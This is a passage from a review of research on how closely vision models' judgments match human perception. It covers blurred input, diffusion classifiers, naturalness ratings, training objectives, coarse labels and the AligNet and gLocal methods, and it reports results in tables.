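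In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. They either blurred the test images for a contrastive image-text model, the ViT-H/14 version of OpenCLIP, or shrank them to 64 × 64 and enlarged them again, without retraining the model.

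| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 96% | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 0.72 |

So a contrastive model with blurred input beats Imagen's record and is only half as far as Imagen from the level at which people agree with each other. Blurring also raised shape bias and error consistency in almost all the other models Wolff and colleagues tried. Past a certain point, more blur kept raising shape bias but lowered error consistency.

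The way the human data were collected seems to explain this. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. Contrast sensitivity, measured by the faintest striped pattern a person can detect, depends on how fine the stripes are and how long they are visible. With plenty of time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. In a brief flash, they lose much of their sensitivity to fine stripes, so the eye and early visual system act roughly like a blur, and the models effectively received detail that people did not.

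Wolff and colleagues calculated contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds from a formula published in 1979. The blur that best matches the curve has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that gave OpenCLIP its error consistency of 0.37. When they used the sensitivity curve itself as the filter, error consistency was almost as high, at 0.365. Because the curve comes from data unrelated to the benchmark, this suggests that the 0.37 was not simply a result of tuning the blur to the benchmark.

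Part of the gain may come from matching human accuracy. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average, and κ can be higher when accuracies match. Imagen's accuracy was already close to people's, which gave it an advantage over unblurred OpenCLIP for reasons that have little to do with generation.

These results undercut the argument that generative training explains Imagen's record, since a contrastive model can do better, but generative training may still contribute. Wolff and colleagues showed that shrinking images is enough to produce a score like Imagen's. They did not test Imagen on larger images, so they did not show that shrinking caused its score.

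Input size also can't explain the shape bias of the other two generators. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 × 512 pixels and Parti images of 256 × 256, and both had a shape bias above 90%. Noise might explain Stable Diffusion's shape bias, but Parti doesn't work by removing noise. Chang Ortega and colleagues found that shape bias rises as a model's training becomes more generative, which is some independent evidence that the objective plays a role. The blurring explanation is therefore strong for error consistency, where only the generator with tiny inputs stood out, but incomplete for shape bias.

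### Backgrounds and large objects

Generative classifiers also make some mistakes that seem less human. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder, so differences in prompt encoding can't explain the results.

The diffusion classifier was better than OpenCLIP at matching properties to the right object. Shown a strawberry and a banana, for instance, a model may choose "a yellow strawberry" because there is yellow in the picture. With fruit in natural colours, OpenCLIP made this mistake 87% of the time and the diffusion classifier 64%. The diffusion classifier also made fewer such mistakes in all six other tests, which covered properties such as shape, material and unnatural colours. Fewer mix-ups did not always mean better recognition, since for materials the diffusion classifier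 chose the right answer much less often than OpenCLIP (8% against 26%).

The classifier's accuracy dropped far more than OpenCLIP's on ImageNet photographs with altered backgrounds. It also relied more on large objects. It could usually reject a caption that was wrong about the largest object in a scene, but it often failed when the caption was wrong about a smaller one.

The scoring rule probably accounts for much of this. Squared error adds up over the whole picture, so a large background contributes more to the score than a small cat in front of it. Clark and Jaini saw a similar effect in Imagen, which often gave a small object the colour of a larger one. People naming an object don't normally weight the parts of a picture by area.

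### Whether a picture looks natural

A generator's loss can also be compared with human judgments without any labels. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested whether 25 image and video generators predict a picture less accurately when people find it unnatural. The generators received an empty or neutral prompt, which gave no information about what was in the picture.

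The first task used the Thatcher illusion. Turning the eyes and mouth of a face upside down makes it look grotesque, but people barely notice if the whole face is upside down too. Fukiage altered 140 faces in this way and showed them upright and upside down. The second task used 288 pairs of computer-rendered scenes in which the alteration made a shadow, reflection or light direction inconsistent with the objects. People rated how natural each picture looked on a scale from 1 to 5.

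For each pair, Fukiage compared two differences:

model: loss(altered) − loss(original)

people: rating(original) − rating(altered)

Both are positive if the alteration makes the picture less plausible. Each loss is an average over 50 or 100 noise levels and 20 noise samples, with the same noise for both pictures in a pair.

The comparison models were 12 encoders, including ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2, which turn images into representations but don't generate images. Each encoder's score was the cosine distance between its representations of the original and altered pictures. Fukiage used each encoder's best layer for each task, then compared the five best generators with the five best encoders.

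| Median correlation with people | Faces | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Five best generators | 0.816 | 0.602 |
| Five best encoders | 0.660 | 0.492 |
| All 25 generators | 0.747 | 0.334 |

The generators' loss contains information about human judgments that the encoders' distances lack. On faces, the generators' median correlation with people was 0.676 after controlling for an encoder, while the encoders' was only 0.130 after controlling for a generator. On lighting, the figures were 0.510 and 0.375, so each kind of score contained information about human judgments that the other lacked.

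Much of the high correlation on faces comes from the basic illusion, in which altered upright faces look far worse than altered inverted ones. When Fukiage removed the average difference between the two orientations, the median correlation across all 25 generators fell from 0.747 to 0.411. The remaining correlation is still clear, so the loss also tracks which faces people find worse.

The effect does not require captions. The largest of three generators trained only on ImageNet photographs and their category labels reached 0.577 on faces, although Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained with captions, reached 0.825. Blur is not an obvious explanation here either, since each altered picture contains almost the same fine detail as its original.

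The comparison with encoders is less even than it looks in the table. The encoders' cosine distance measures how much a picture changed but not whether it got better or worse, whereas the generators' difference in loss can be positive or negative. Picking the top five from 25 generators but only 12 encoders also favoured the generators, though choosing the best layer favoured the encoders. On lighting, a typical generator did worse than the best encoders. Fukiage also acknowledges that ready-made models differ in many ways besides their training objective.

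Loss is also a poor measure of naturalness outside carefully matched pairs. A single picture's loss had little relation to people's ratings, because busy pictures are harder to predict than plain ones. When Fukiage deleted a shadow from a scene, the loss went down even though the scene was now physically impossible. People objected strongly to reflections of slightly the wrong colour, but the generators' loss hardly changed.

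### Why loss and distance can disagree

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among the five best generative models on the face task, but Linhardt and colleagues found that the distances between its representations scored only about a third of the way from chance to the noise ceiling on THINGS. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but there is a good reason why a model could do well when scored by its loss and badly when scored by its distances.

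Cosine similarity gives every number in a layer the same importance per unit of size, while the loss depends on how the rest of the network uses those numbers. Suppose one number in a layer responds to whether the eyes in a face are the right way up, and a thousand others respond to colour and layout. Turning the eyes upside down changes that one number and leaves the others nearly the same, so the cosine barely changes. But later layers can multiply that number by a large weight and use it to predict the pixels around the eyes, so the loss may rise sharply.

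The large gains from linear probes on diffusion models fit this account, since a probe can also give more weight to a small but useful number. But Fukiage's study doesn't test the account directly. None of the 12 encoders was a generator, so the study doesn't compare a generator's loss with the distances in its own layers. Computing both for the same face pairs would be an easy test.

Researchers could also try to build a concept geometry from the loss. For each THINGS photograph, they could measure how much each of the 1,854 object names helps the model remove noise, and count two photographs as similar if the same names help both. This would take about 3.4 million photograph-name pairs, or nearly 70 million denoising runs at 20 per pair. The text encoder would remain a problem, as it was for the odd-one-out scores with prompts, because a high score might show only that the encoder represents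 the names of similar things similarly.

### Why these tests do not measure concept geometry

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer was right. A model that mistakes a distorted cat for a dog gets the same score as one that mistakes it for an aeroplane, although the first mistake fits human similarity judgments much better.

Wolff and colleagues raised OpenCLIP's error consistency by about a third by blurring its input images. They did not change its weights, so its representations of unblurred photographs, and the distances between them, stayed the same. Much of the benchmark score must therefore reflect which details an observer can use in a degraded image rather than how the observer organizes concepts.

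Shape bias is more relevant to the question, since a network that relies on texture might well place a cat with elephant skin near elephants. But it measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, which rarely happens in ordinary photographs. A network could classify every such conflicting image by shape and still place cats no closer to dogs than to candelabras.

Naturalness judgments compare a picture with an altered version of itself. To match people's judgments, a generator needs to capture regularities such as how the parts of a face normally fit together or where a shadow should fall. A match is some evidence that learning to generate images can give a model human-like knowledge of the visual world. However, the original and altered pictures depict the same kind of thing, such as a face or a teapot, so the ratings don't show which kinds of things people treat as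 alike.

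## Experiments that change only the training objective

Three studies from 2026 train their own networks, which avoids many of the confounds in surveys of existing networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues vary how much a network learns from labels and how much from modelling the images themselves. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues) trains one architecture on six tasks and compares the resulting networks with human judgments of face similarity. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner) varies only the number of categories the labels distinguish.

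| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels against images | weight on each part of the loss | architecture, size, images | six benchmarks, none with object triplets |
| Faces | task and, in part, training images | architecture | similarity of pairs of faces |
| Coarse labels | number of categories | architecture, images, training recipe | THINGS triplets |

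### How one network can both classify and model images

A classifier's last layer produces one number per category, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x, y)) / Σ exp(f(x, y′))

Here f(x, y) is the logit for label y, and y′ runs over all the labels. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "candelabra". The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 0.88. If all three logits were 5 lower, every exponential would shrink by the same factor and the probabilities would stay the same. Ordinary training therefore does not constrain the overall level of the logits.

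A joint energy-based model (JEM), a method from Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), uses this free level to represent how probable the image itself is. It treats the exponential of a logit as the probability of the image and the label together, up to a constant Z that makes all the probabilities add up to 1:

p(x, y) = exp(f(x, y)) / Z

Adding this up over the labels gives the probability density of the image:

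p(x) = Σ exp(f(x, y)) / Z

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels Z and gives back the softmax, so the network classifies exactly as before. In the example, lowering all the logits by 5 would not change the classification but would make the photograph about 148 times less probable.

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible image, so training compares real images with images that the network produces. The network takes an image from an earlier round and changes it in 20 small steps, each of which tends to raise p(x) and adds a little noise. Training then raises the unnormalised probability of the real images and lowers that of the produced ones. Once the network can't distinguish the two kinds of image, these two effects cancel. This technique is called contrastive divergence, but it doesn't involve matching pairs of images as SimCLR does.

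Chang Ortega and colleagues train the network to maximise a weighted sum:

α · c · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y | x)

With α = 0 the network learns only from labels, and with α = 1 it learns only to model images. The factor c rescales the first term so that both terms influence the weights about equally at α = 0.5. The researchers trained eleven networks on each of three kinds of data: ImageNet photographs, small photographs in ten categories, and computer-rendered surfaces. Within each series, α rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, while the architecture, network size and images stayed the same.

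To save computation, the ImageNet series used images that a frozen autoencoder had compressed, as Stable Diffusion does. The autoencoder alone matched people less well than the networks that combined both objectives, so it does not explain their results.

### The best match lies in between

On all six benchmarks, the network closest to people had an α somewhere in the middle.

| What people did | Best α |
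|---|---|
| Marked the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object | 0.3 |
| Rated how glossy rendered surfaces look | 0.5 |
| Named objects in distorted or otherwise altered pictures | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Named images whose shape and texture conflict | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Chose which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original | 0.6 |
| Labelled small, sometimes ambiguous photographs | 0.8 |

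The last of these uses about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs, and compares the spread of people's answers across the categories with the spread of the network's probabilities. Networks trained only on labels predicted the most common answer but underestimated how often people disagree. Giving the images more weight in training spread the networks' answers out more, but too much weight blurred the categories. None of the networks learned from the human disagreements.

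On the image patches, the network with α = 0.6 scored highest of all the models compared. It also nearly equalled the best supervised model (57.5% against 58.4%) on a companion task that tests whether a distortion is noticeable at all. On altered pictures, networks with intermediate values of α had higher error consistency with people than those at either extreme, but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on far more data and with text.

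Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached nearly 70% in the best mixed networks, compared with about 96% in people. Intermediate values of α seem to score best on this benchmark only because the researchers measured distance from people on accuracy and shape bias together. They suggest that local texture is often enough to guess a label, whereas an image is probable only if it makes sense as a whole.

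A further test supports this explanation. The researchers took images with conflicting cues and used each network to adjust them towards higher p(x), with the same small steps as in training. For networks with α of 0.3 or more, the adjustment made classifications follow shape more often. It made almost no difference for the network trained only on labels (α = 0), so the added noise alone can't explain the effect. The adjustment also weakens fine texture, so it may work partly like the blurring that raised shape bias in other models.

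### How strong is the evidence for a middle optimum?

Neither extreme value of α gave the best score on any of the six benchmarks, but this could be chance, because nine of the eleven networks use values in between. If α made no difference and the benchmarks were independent, one of those nine would come first on all six about 30% of the time. Stronger evidence is that scores tend to rise towards the middle values of α and then fall again, though most of these curves come from only two training runs per network, and those for the ambiguous photographs come from three.

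The purely generative network (α = 1) was also at an unfair disadvantage on the three benchmarks that depend on naming things (altered pictures, conflicting cues and ambiguous photographs). Nothing in its loss connects a particular logit to the word "cat", so its labels are arbitrary and it could not have won on these benchmarks. Chang Ortega and colleagues call its shape-bias scores unreliable for this reason. The networks at α = 0.9 did learn labels and still never came first, which is better evidence that too much weight on the images does harm. The image patches and gloss ratings are fairer tests of the generative end, because the researchers used the network's internal representations for them.

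None of the six benchmarks uses an odd-one-out task with three objects. The image-patch task measures similarity, but between two damaged copies of the same patch, so it doesn't test whether a cat is closer to a dog than to a candelabra.

Chang Ortega and colleagues think the best α is lower when a task depends on telling categories apart, and higher when it depends on how unusual an image is. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, the best α for THINGS triplets is probably fairly low, since people choose mostly by what kind of thing each object is.

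### The gloss result, reversed

One of the benchmarks revisits an older argument for generative training. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) compared a PixelVAE, a variational autoencoder trained without labels, with a supervised ResNet on images of bumpy surfaces that varied in gloss, lighting and relief. The PixelVAE predicted human gloss ratings better, which seemed to show that people learn to see gloss by modelling images.

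Chang Ortega and colleagues first reproduced this result almost exactly. They then trained the eleven JEMs on the same images and compared them with the average ratings that 20 people gave to 50 surfaces. With the architecture held fixed, the network that learned only from labels matched the ratings better than the one that learned only to model images. The best network, at α = 0.5, also matched them better than both the PixelVAE and the ResNet. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that the original advantage came from differences in architecture, not the objective.

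This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a single generative model and a single supervised one. It doesn't show that all purely generative training does badly on gloss, because a JEM is only one kind of generative model and is difficult to train. Contrastive divergence needed careful stabilising, and batch normalisation, a common technique, often stopped the networks from converging. A low score at α = 1 may partly reflect these problems. The PixelVAE, which had about as many weights as the JEM of matching design, was still a strong competitor.

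### Six networks that learned from faces

Guo and colleagues trained six networks with the VGG-16 architecture. Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from synthetic faces. Two variational autoencoders learned to reconstruct the same kinds of image. A fifth network learned to classify ImageNet objects.

The sixth network learned inverse rendering. Its synthetic faces come from the Basel Face Model, which builds a 3D face and renders it from a chosen angle under chosen lighting. Given a rendered face, the network estimated the 508 numbers used to produce it: 398 for shape and texture, 100 for expression and 10 for pose and lighting. The researchers call this objective inverse-generative, but it is closer to supervised learning with very detailed labels, because the network learns from the correct numbers for each face and neither produces images nor models their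 distribution. Of the six networks, only the two autoencoders are generative models.

In each trial, one of 864 participants placed six pairs of faces along a vertical line, with the most dissimilar pair at the top and any pair that seemed to show the same person at the bottom. For each network, the researchers ranked the same six pairs by the distance between the two faces' representations and correlated this ranking with the participant's. The only thing they fitted to human judgments was the choice of layer, for which they used other participants' judgments.

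### Choosing faces on which the networks disagree

With randomly chosen faces seen from the front, no two of the six networks differed significantly. This problem is common when comparing networks with people. Two faces with different shapes usually also differ in colour and texture, so a network can rank the pairs well for the wrong reason.

The solution is to construct images for which the networks make different predictions, known as controversial stimuli. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used such images to pit neural networks against each other as models of human cognition. Guo and colleagues adapted the idea to sets of faces. They treated each network in turn as if it were the human participant and used one copy of it to generate answers. Then they measured how well a second copy, trained from a different random start, predicted those answers, and how well the best rival network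 did. The score for a set of faces was the average of

u = −exp(−10 · d)

where d is the second copy's correlation with the answers minus the best rival's. If the copy reaches 0.8 and the rival 0.7, u is about −0.37. If the rival reaches 0.9, u is about −2.7. A low score therefore mostly comes from cases in which the wrong network would win. The researchers adjusted the faces step by step to raise the average, within limits that kept them looking like faces.

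The inverse-rendering network led the autoencoder trained on synthetic faces by only 0.03 on random frontal faces but by 0.26 on controversial ones. These figures are differences in correlation with people's judgments, after a standard transformation that barely changes small correlations. Within each kind of face, the networks ranked in mostly the same order on random and controversial pairs, so the procedure seems to magnify real differences without creating new ones. The size of a gap on controversial faces is still a poor guide to its size on ordinary faces, because the researchers chose the controversial faces to make it large.

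### When a generative network wins, and when it loses

The cleanest test of the training objective compares an autoencoder with an identification network trained on the same kind of image. Guo and colleagues' results allow this comparison for three kinds of face: synthetic faces from the front, synthetic faces at varied angles, and photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3, an image generator. A positive number means the autoencoder matched human judgments more closely than the identification network did.

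| Faces that people judged | Both trained on photographs | Both trained on synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, frontal, random | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic, frontal, controversial | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| Synthetic, varied pose, random | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Synthetic, varied pose, controversial | +0.25 | −0.26 |
| Photorealistic, random | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Photorealistic, controversial | −0.26 | −0.07 |

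Differences of 0.02 or less were not statistically significant, and all the others were. On synthetic faces at varied angles, the autoencoder trained on photographs clearly beat the identification network and tied with inverse rendering for first place. On photorealistic faces, it lost to the identification network by about as much. When both networks were trained on synthetic faces, the autoencoder never beat the identification network.

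Guo and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder has to represent things like pose to reconstruct a face, which may help it separate pose from the face itself. This need to reconstruct everything could also explain its failure on photorealistic faces. Those pictures vary in background and lighting, and an autoencoder has to encode the background, which participants were told to ignore. The synthetic faces have no background, so the result fits Balestriero and LeCun's finding that reconstruction and recognition conflict much less without backgrounds.

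The inverse rendering network did well on both random and controversial synthetic faces, which is less surprising because it trained on faces from the same renderer. The network trained to identify people from photographs beat the other five on random photorealistic faces. It tied for best on controversial photorealistic faces with the ImageNet classifier, which was never trained to tell faces apart.

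Averaged over all six conditions, the networks trained on inverse rendering, identification from photographs, and object classification did best and were statistically indistinguishable. Both autoencoders scored lower. The difference between objectives matters less here than whatever all six networks lack, since even the best network was 0.44 below the noise ceiling, about three times the gap between the best and the worst network (0.15).

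These results also call for caution because each objective had a single implementation and VGG-16 is an old architecture. The best layer changed from one kind of face to another, so the results don't show that any single layer holds the human-like representation. A variational autoencoder is a much weaker generator than a diffusion model, so diffusion models may not share its failure on photorealistic faces. Face judgments also concern differences within one category, so they can show whether a network weighs the same facial properties as people do, but not how it arranges different categories, such as faces, dogs and candelabras.

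### Teaching a network only eight categories

Of the three studies, only Mehta and Bonner's uses THINGS. They trained networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet photographs and changed only the labels, from the usual 1,000 categories down to as few as two.

To make the coarse labels, they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which CLIP's representations of the photographs vary most, then a second direction, and so on. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first direction gives two categories, also splitting at the median of the second gives four, and adding the third gives eight. The first direction roughly separates natural things from manufactured ones. A label from eight categories carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for the standard labels.

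The researchers used RSA to compare each network with the 66 dimensions that SPoSE had found in the THINGS answers. They chose the best layer using 370 concepts and computed the score on the other 1,484. With labels from CLIP, every coarsely trained network scored higher than every 1,000-category network in three training runs of each, even when the coarse labels had only two categories. In a version of the analysis with 380 test concepts, the correlation with human similarities was 0.576 for the eight-category network and 0.392 for the 1,000-category network. The coarse network did better on 82% of individual concepts and, on average, in every broad group, such as animals, food and tools.

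The pattern also held for ResNet-50 and two more recent architectures, and the advantage was largest for the recent ones. Networks trained with coarse labels on only about 1% of the photographs matched human judgments better than a 1,000-category network trained on all of them. But the coarse labels came from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of images, so this does not mean that 10,000 photographs are enough on their own.

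The coarse networks also scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a later member of the DINO family. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the ready-made networks differ in data and training recipe. The comparison with 1,000-category training is much stronger evidence.

A likely reason for the result is that, with eight categories, cats and dogs will often share a label, so the loss rewards treating them alike. The standard loss doesn't directly reward this, and neither loss rewards treating a cat like a candelabra.

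All the networks were trained with label smoothing, which may exaggerate the gap. In the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues, label smoothing was associated with a clearly lower THINGS score. If it lowers the score more with 1,000 categories than with eight, it accounts for part of the coarse networks' lead. It is unlikely to explain all of the lead, since ready-made networks with other training recipes also scored lower.

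### Does the human-like structure come from CLIP?

CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its main directions may already reflect human concepts. The coarse networks' scores could then come from CLIP rather than from the coarseness of the labels. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that any amount of knowledge could have gone into drawing the boundaries between labels, even though each label carries only three bits.

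Training on labels derived from AlexNet or a supervised vision transformer also beat 1,000-category training at every number of categories. Labels from DINOv3 beat it with eight or more categories, but not with two or four. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so the effect does not depend on captions.

The researchers also made labels from WordNet, a dictionary that people organised into a hierarchy, with "cat" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". Training on these broader categories matched people better than training on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, but only when there were at least ten broad categories. For another set of labels, the researchers sorted the ImageNet categories into eight groups by whether they were natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model drafted the sorting, and the researchers corrected it by hand. These groups gave results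 similar to those from CLIP.

Networks trained on labels made by splitting the photographs by their raw pixels matched recordings from the human and macaque visual cortex even less well than untrained networks did. This makes it unlikely that just any coarse division would be enough, although brain recordings are not similarity judgments.

The controls show that CLIP is not necessary, but every set of labels that worked contained knowledge about kinds of things, either from people or from a previously trained network. The experiments therefore show that a small amount of the right structure is enough to organize a whole network in a human-like way, but not that a network would develop that structure without help, except perhaps in the case of DINOv3.

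Copying a simplified version of an existing representation does not seem to be enough either. Mehta and Bonner reduced the representations of the 1,000-category network and a coarse network to the same number of most important directions. When they kept three or more directions, the 1,000-category network still matched people less well than the coarse one.

The advantage might also be smaller on a test of finer distinctions. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises the question of whether networks match people only on broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, or also on distinctions within them. Random THINGS triplets mostly test the broad categories, which are what coarse labels teach. A network trained on eight categories might do worse than a standard classifier at deciding whether a wolf is closer to a fox or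 to a poodle.

### Where the three studies agree and clash

All three studies find that changing the objective while keeping the architecture the same can change how well a network matches people, but they give little support to purely generative training. In both the gloss study and the face study, when networks were trained and tested on the same kind of synthetic image, those that learned from labels matched people better than those that learned to model or reconstruct images. The one clear success for a generative network was on faces at varied angles. It required training on photographs and did not extend to photorealistic faces.

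Chang Ortega and colleagues improve on ordinary classifiers by adding a generative term, while Mehta and Bonner do so by using coarser labels and no generative term. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks differ, but the second weakens the first. In the ImageNet series, the network with α = 0 is an ordinary 1,000-category classifier, the kind that Mehta and Bonner found to be a poor match for human similarity judgments. Some of the generative term's benefit might come from counteracting such fine labels, and a network trained on eight categories might gain less from it. Retraining the eleven JEMs with coarse labels would show whether the two improvements add up.

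### The missing experiment

None of the three studies trains a contrastive network, and none scores a generative network on THINGS. The most direct test would be to train a diffusion model and a contrastive network on the same images with the same architecture, then score both on THINGS triplets.

ImageNet photographs without labels or captions would be sensible training data, since SimCLR already has a score for them. The shared architecture could be a vision transformer, because diffusion transformers and many contrastive networks already use similar designs. Two supervised networks, one trained with 1,000 categories and one with eight, would help calibrate the results. If the eight-category network did not score much higher than the other, something would be wrong with the setup. Each objective would need several training runs to separate real differences from chance.

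Some differences between the objectives are hard to remove. SimCLR needs altered copies of each photograph and a diffusion model needs noisy input, and either could affect the scores alone. To test this, researchers could train a contrastive network on noisy images as well, and a diffusion model on crops and colour distortions as well. If the gap in scores between the objectives remained, the alterations would be a less likely explanation. The researchers would also have to decide whether to give both networks the same number of images or the same amount of computation, and ideally they would report results for both.

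Choosing the diffusion model's layer and noise level on one set of concepts and scoring the model on another would keep lucky choices from inflating its score. Mehta and Bonner did this when choosing layers.

Random triplets might still hide the difference, as random faces did. The researchers could search the roughly 26,000 THINGS photographs for triplets on which the networks choose different odd ones out, then collect new human answers for those. In one such triplet, a diffusion model might group two objects with similar backgrounds, while a contrastive network might group two objects that often occur together. A few thousand of these triplets could separate the two objectives more clearly than millions of random ones, because both networks would give the same answer on most random triplets.

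## Training models on human similarity judgments

Researchers can also adjust a trained network to fit human similarity judgments. If a small correction is enough, the network probably already represented the properties people use to judge similarity but gave them too little weight. If only extensive retraining works, it may not have represented some of those properties.

The type of correction matters as much as the amount of human data, because retraining all of a network's weights can add distinctions missing from its representations, whereas a linear probe can't.

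### Correcting a network without damaging it

Fitting a probe only to THINGS answers can badly damage a model's representations. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, fitted such a probe to CLIP ViT-L/14 and found that only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. When the model learned new categories from five examples per category, its average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. THINGS answers mostly concern broad kinds of object, so the fit does not require the probe to preserve the difference between two breeds of dog.

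Their solution, the global-and-local transform (gLocal), is still linear but minimises three terms:

(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is the usual loss on human answers. L_local grows when images that were close neighbours in the original representation stop being close, and α sets the balance between the two. The last term pulls the matrix W towards cI, which would only rescale the representation.

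With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and accuracy with five examples rose to 69.9%. Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 46.7% to 60.1%, about the same as with the harmful probe. CLIP's similarity judgments could therefore match people's much better on broad categories without losing fine distinctions.

The transform helped networks trained only on ImageNet much less. It improved their few-shot accuracy on two datasets that test broad categories but barely changed it on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transform works only if a network already represents the concepts people use to organize things.

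### How AligNet works

AligNet retrains whole networks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compared it with fine-tuning directly on THINGS. In the two networks they tried, direct fine-tuning nearly always reduced accuracy at learning ImageNet categories from one example. It also gave lower THINGS scores than AligNet did. THINGS has 4.7 million answers, but they cover only 1,854 photographs. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that networks overfit to this small set of images and forget earlier skills.

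AligNet therefore uses the human answers to train a teacher, which then labels many more images.

1. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large image-text network. The researchers keep its weights fixed and fit a linear correction to THINGS. Instead of single answers, they use the probabilities that VICE predicts for each triplet, so the teacher also learns how much people disagree. Its odd-one-out accuracy rises from 44.2% to 61.7%.
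2. The corrected teacher computes a representation of each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, and an algorithm sorts these into clusters. The researchers draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gives the probability that each pair belongs together.
3. Other networks, the students, learn to reproduce those probabilities. A penalty discourages their weights from moving far from where they started.

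The students' loss for one triplet is

Σ p · log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives "cat and dog" 0.90 and the two pairs with the candelabra 0.05 each. A student that gives every pair a third has a loss of about 0.70. If the teacher had also been undecided, the same student would have a loss of zero. Students therefore learn when to be unsure as well as which answer to give.

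### How far does a linear correction get?

The researchers also tried two partial versions of the procedure. One uses human answers to fit a linear correction to the student without changing its weights. The other retrains the student with a teacher that was not trained on human similarity judgments. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS.

| Network | Training | Original | Linear correction | Retrained, uncorrected teacher | AligNet |
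|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised, ImageNet | 39.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| ViT-B | supervised, ImageNet | 34.9% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | supervised, ImageNet | 34.8% | 44.4% | 49.3% | 60.8% |
| DINO | self-supervised, ImageNet | 46.8% | 56.8% | 47.9% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised, larger collection | 51.2% | 60.5% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| CapPa | writing captions | 40.6% | 61.0% | 47.0% | 62.1% |
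| SigLIP ViT-B | contrastive, captions | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

The linear correction alone achieves about 95% of AligNet's gain for SigLIP and CapPa, 85% for DINOv2, and only 37% for the supervised ViT-L. So networks that learned from captions or from a large, varied collection of images seem to contain most of the relevant structure but to weight it differently than people do. The ImageNet classifiers seem to lack much of it, at least in a form that a linear transformation of a late layer can recover.

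Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, tested each layer of several vision transformers and found that the middle layers matched human similarity judgments best. A classifier might therefore represent some human-like structure in its middle layers and lose it by the final layer.

A student model's score after AligNet training is weak evidence of what the model had learned beforehand. A ViT-B trained from random weights on AligNet alone did almost as well on THINGS as the pretrained students. Full retraining can evidently supply nearly all the structure the task needs, so only the linear correction helps to distinguish concepts that a pretrained model underweights from concepts it lacks.

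The student models also learn things from the teacher that don't come from the similarity judgments. ViT-L gained 14.5 points with the uncorrected teacher, presumably because that teacher, SigLIP, had learned from captions, and correcting the teacher added another 11.5. DINOv2 got slightly worse with the uncorrected teacher, so its whole gain depends on the human judgments.

### Coarse and fine distinctions

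The AligNet team collected the Levels dataset from 473 people. It has three kinds of ImageNet triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. People took longest on the coarse triplets (median 3.25 seconds) and were fastest on the class-boundary triplets (2.04 seconds).

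| Accuracy before → after AligNet | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| ViT-L, supervised | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| DINO | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| CapPa | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
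| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

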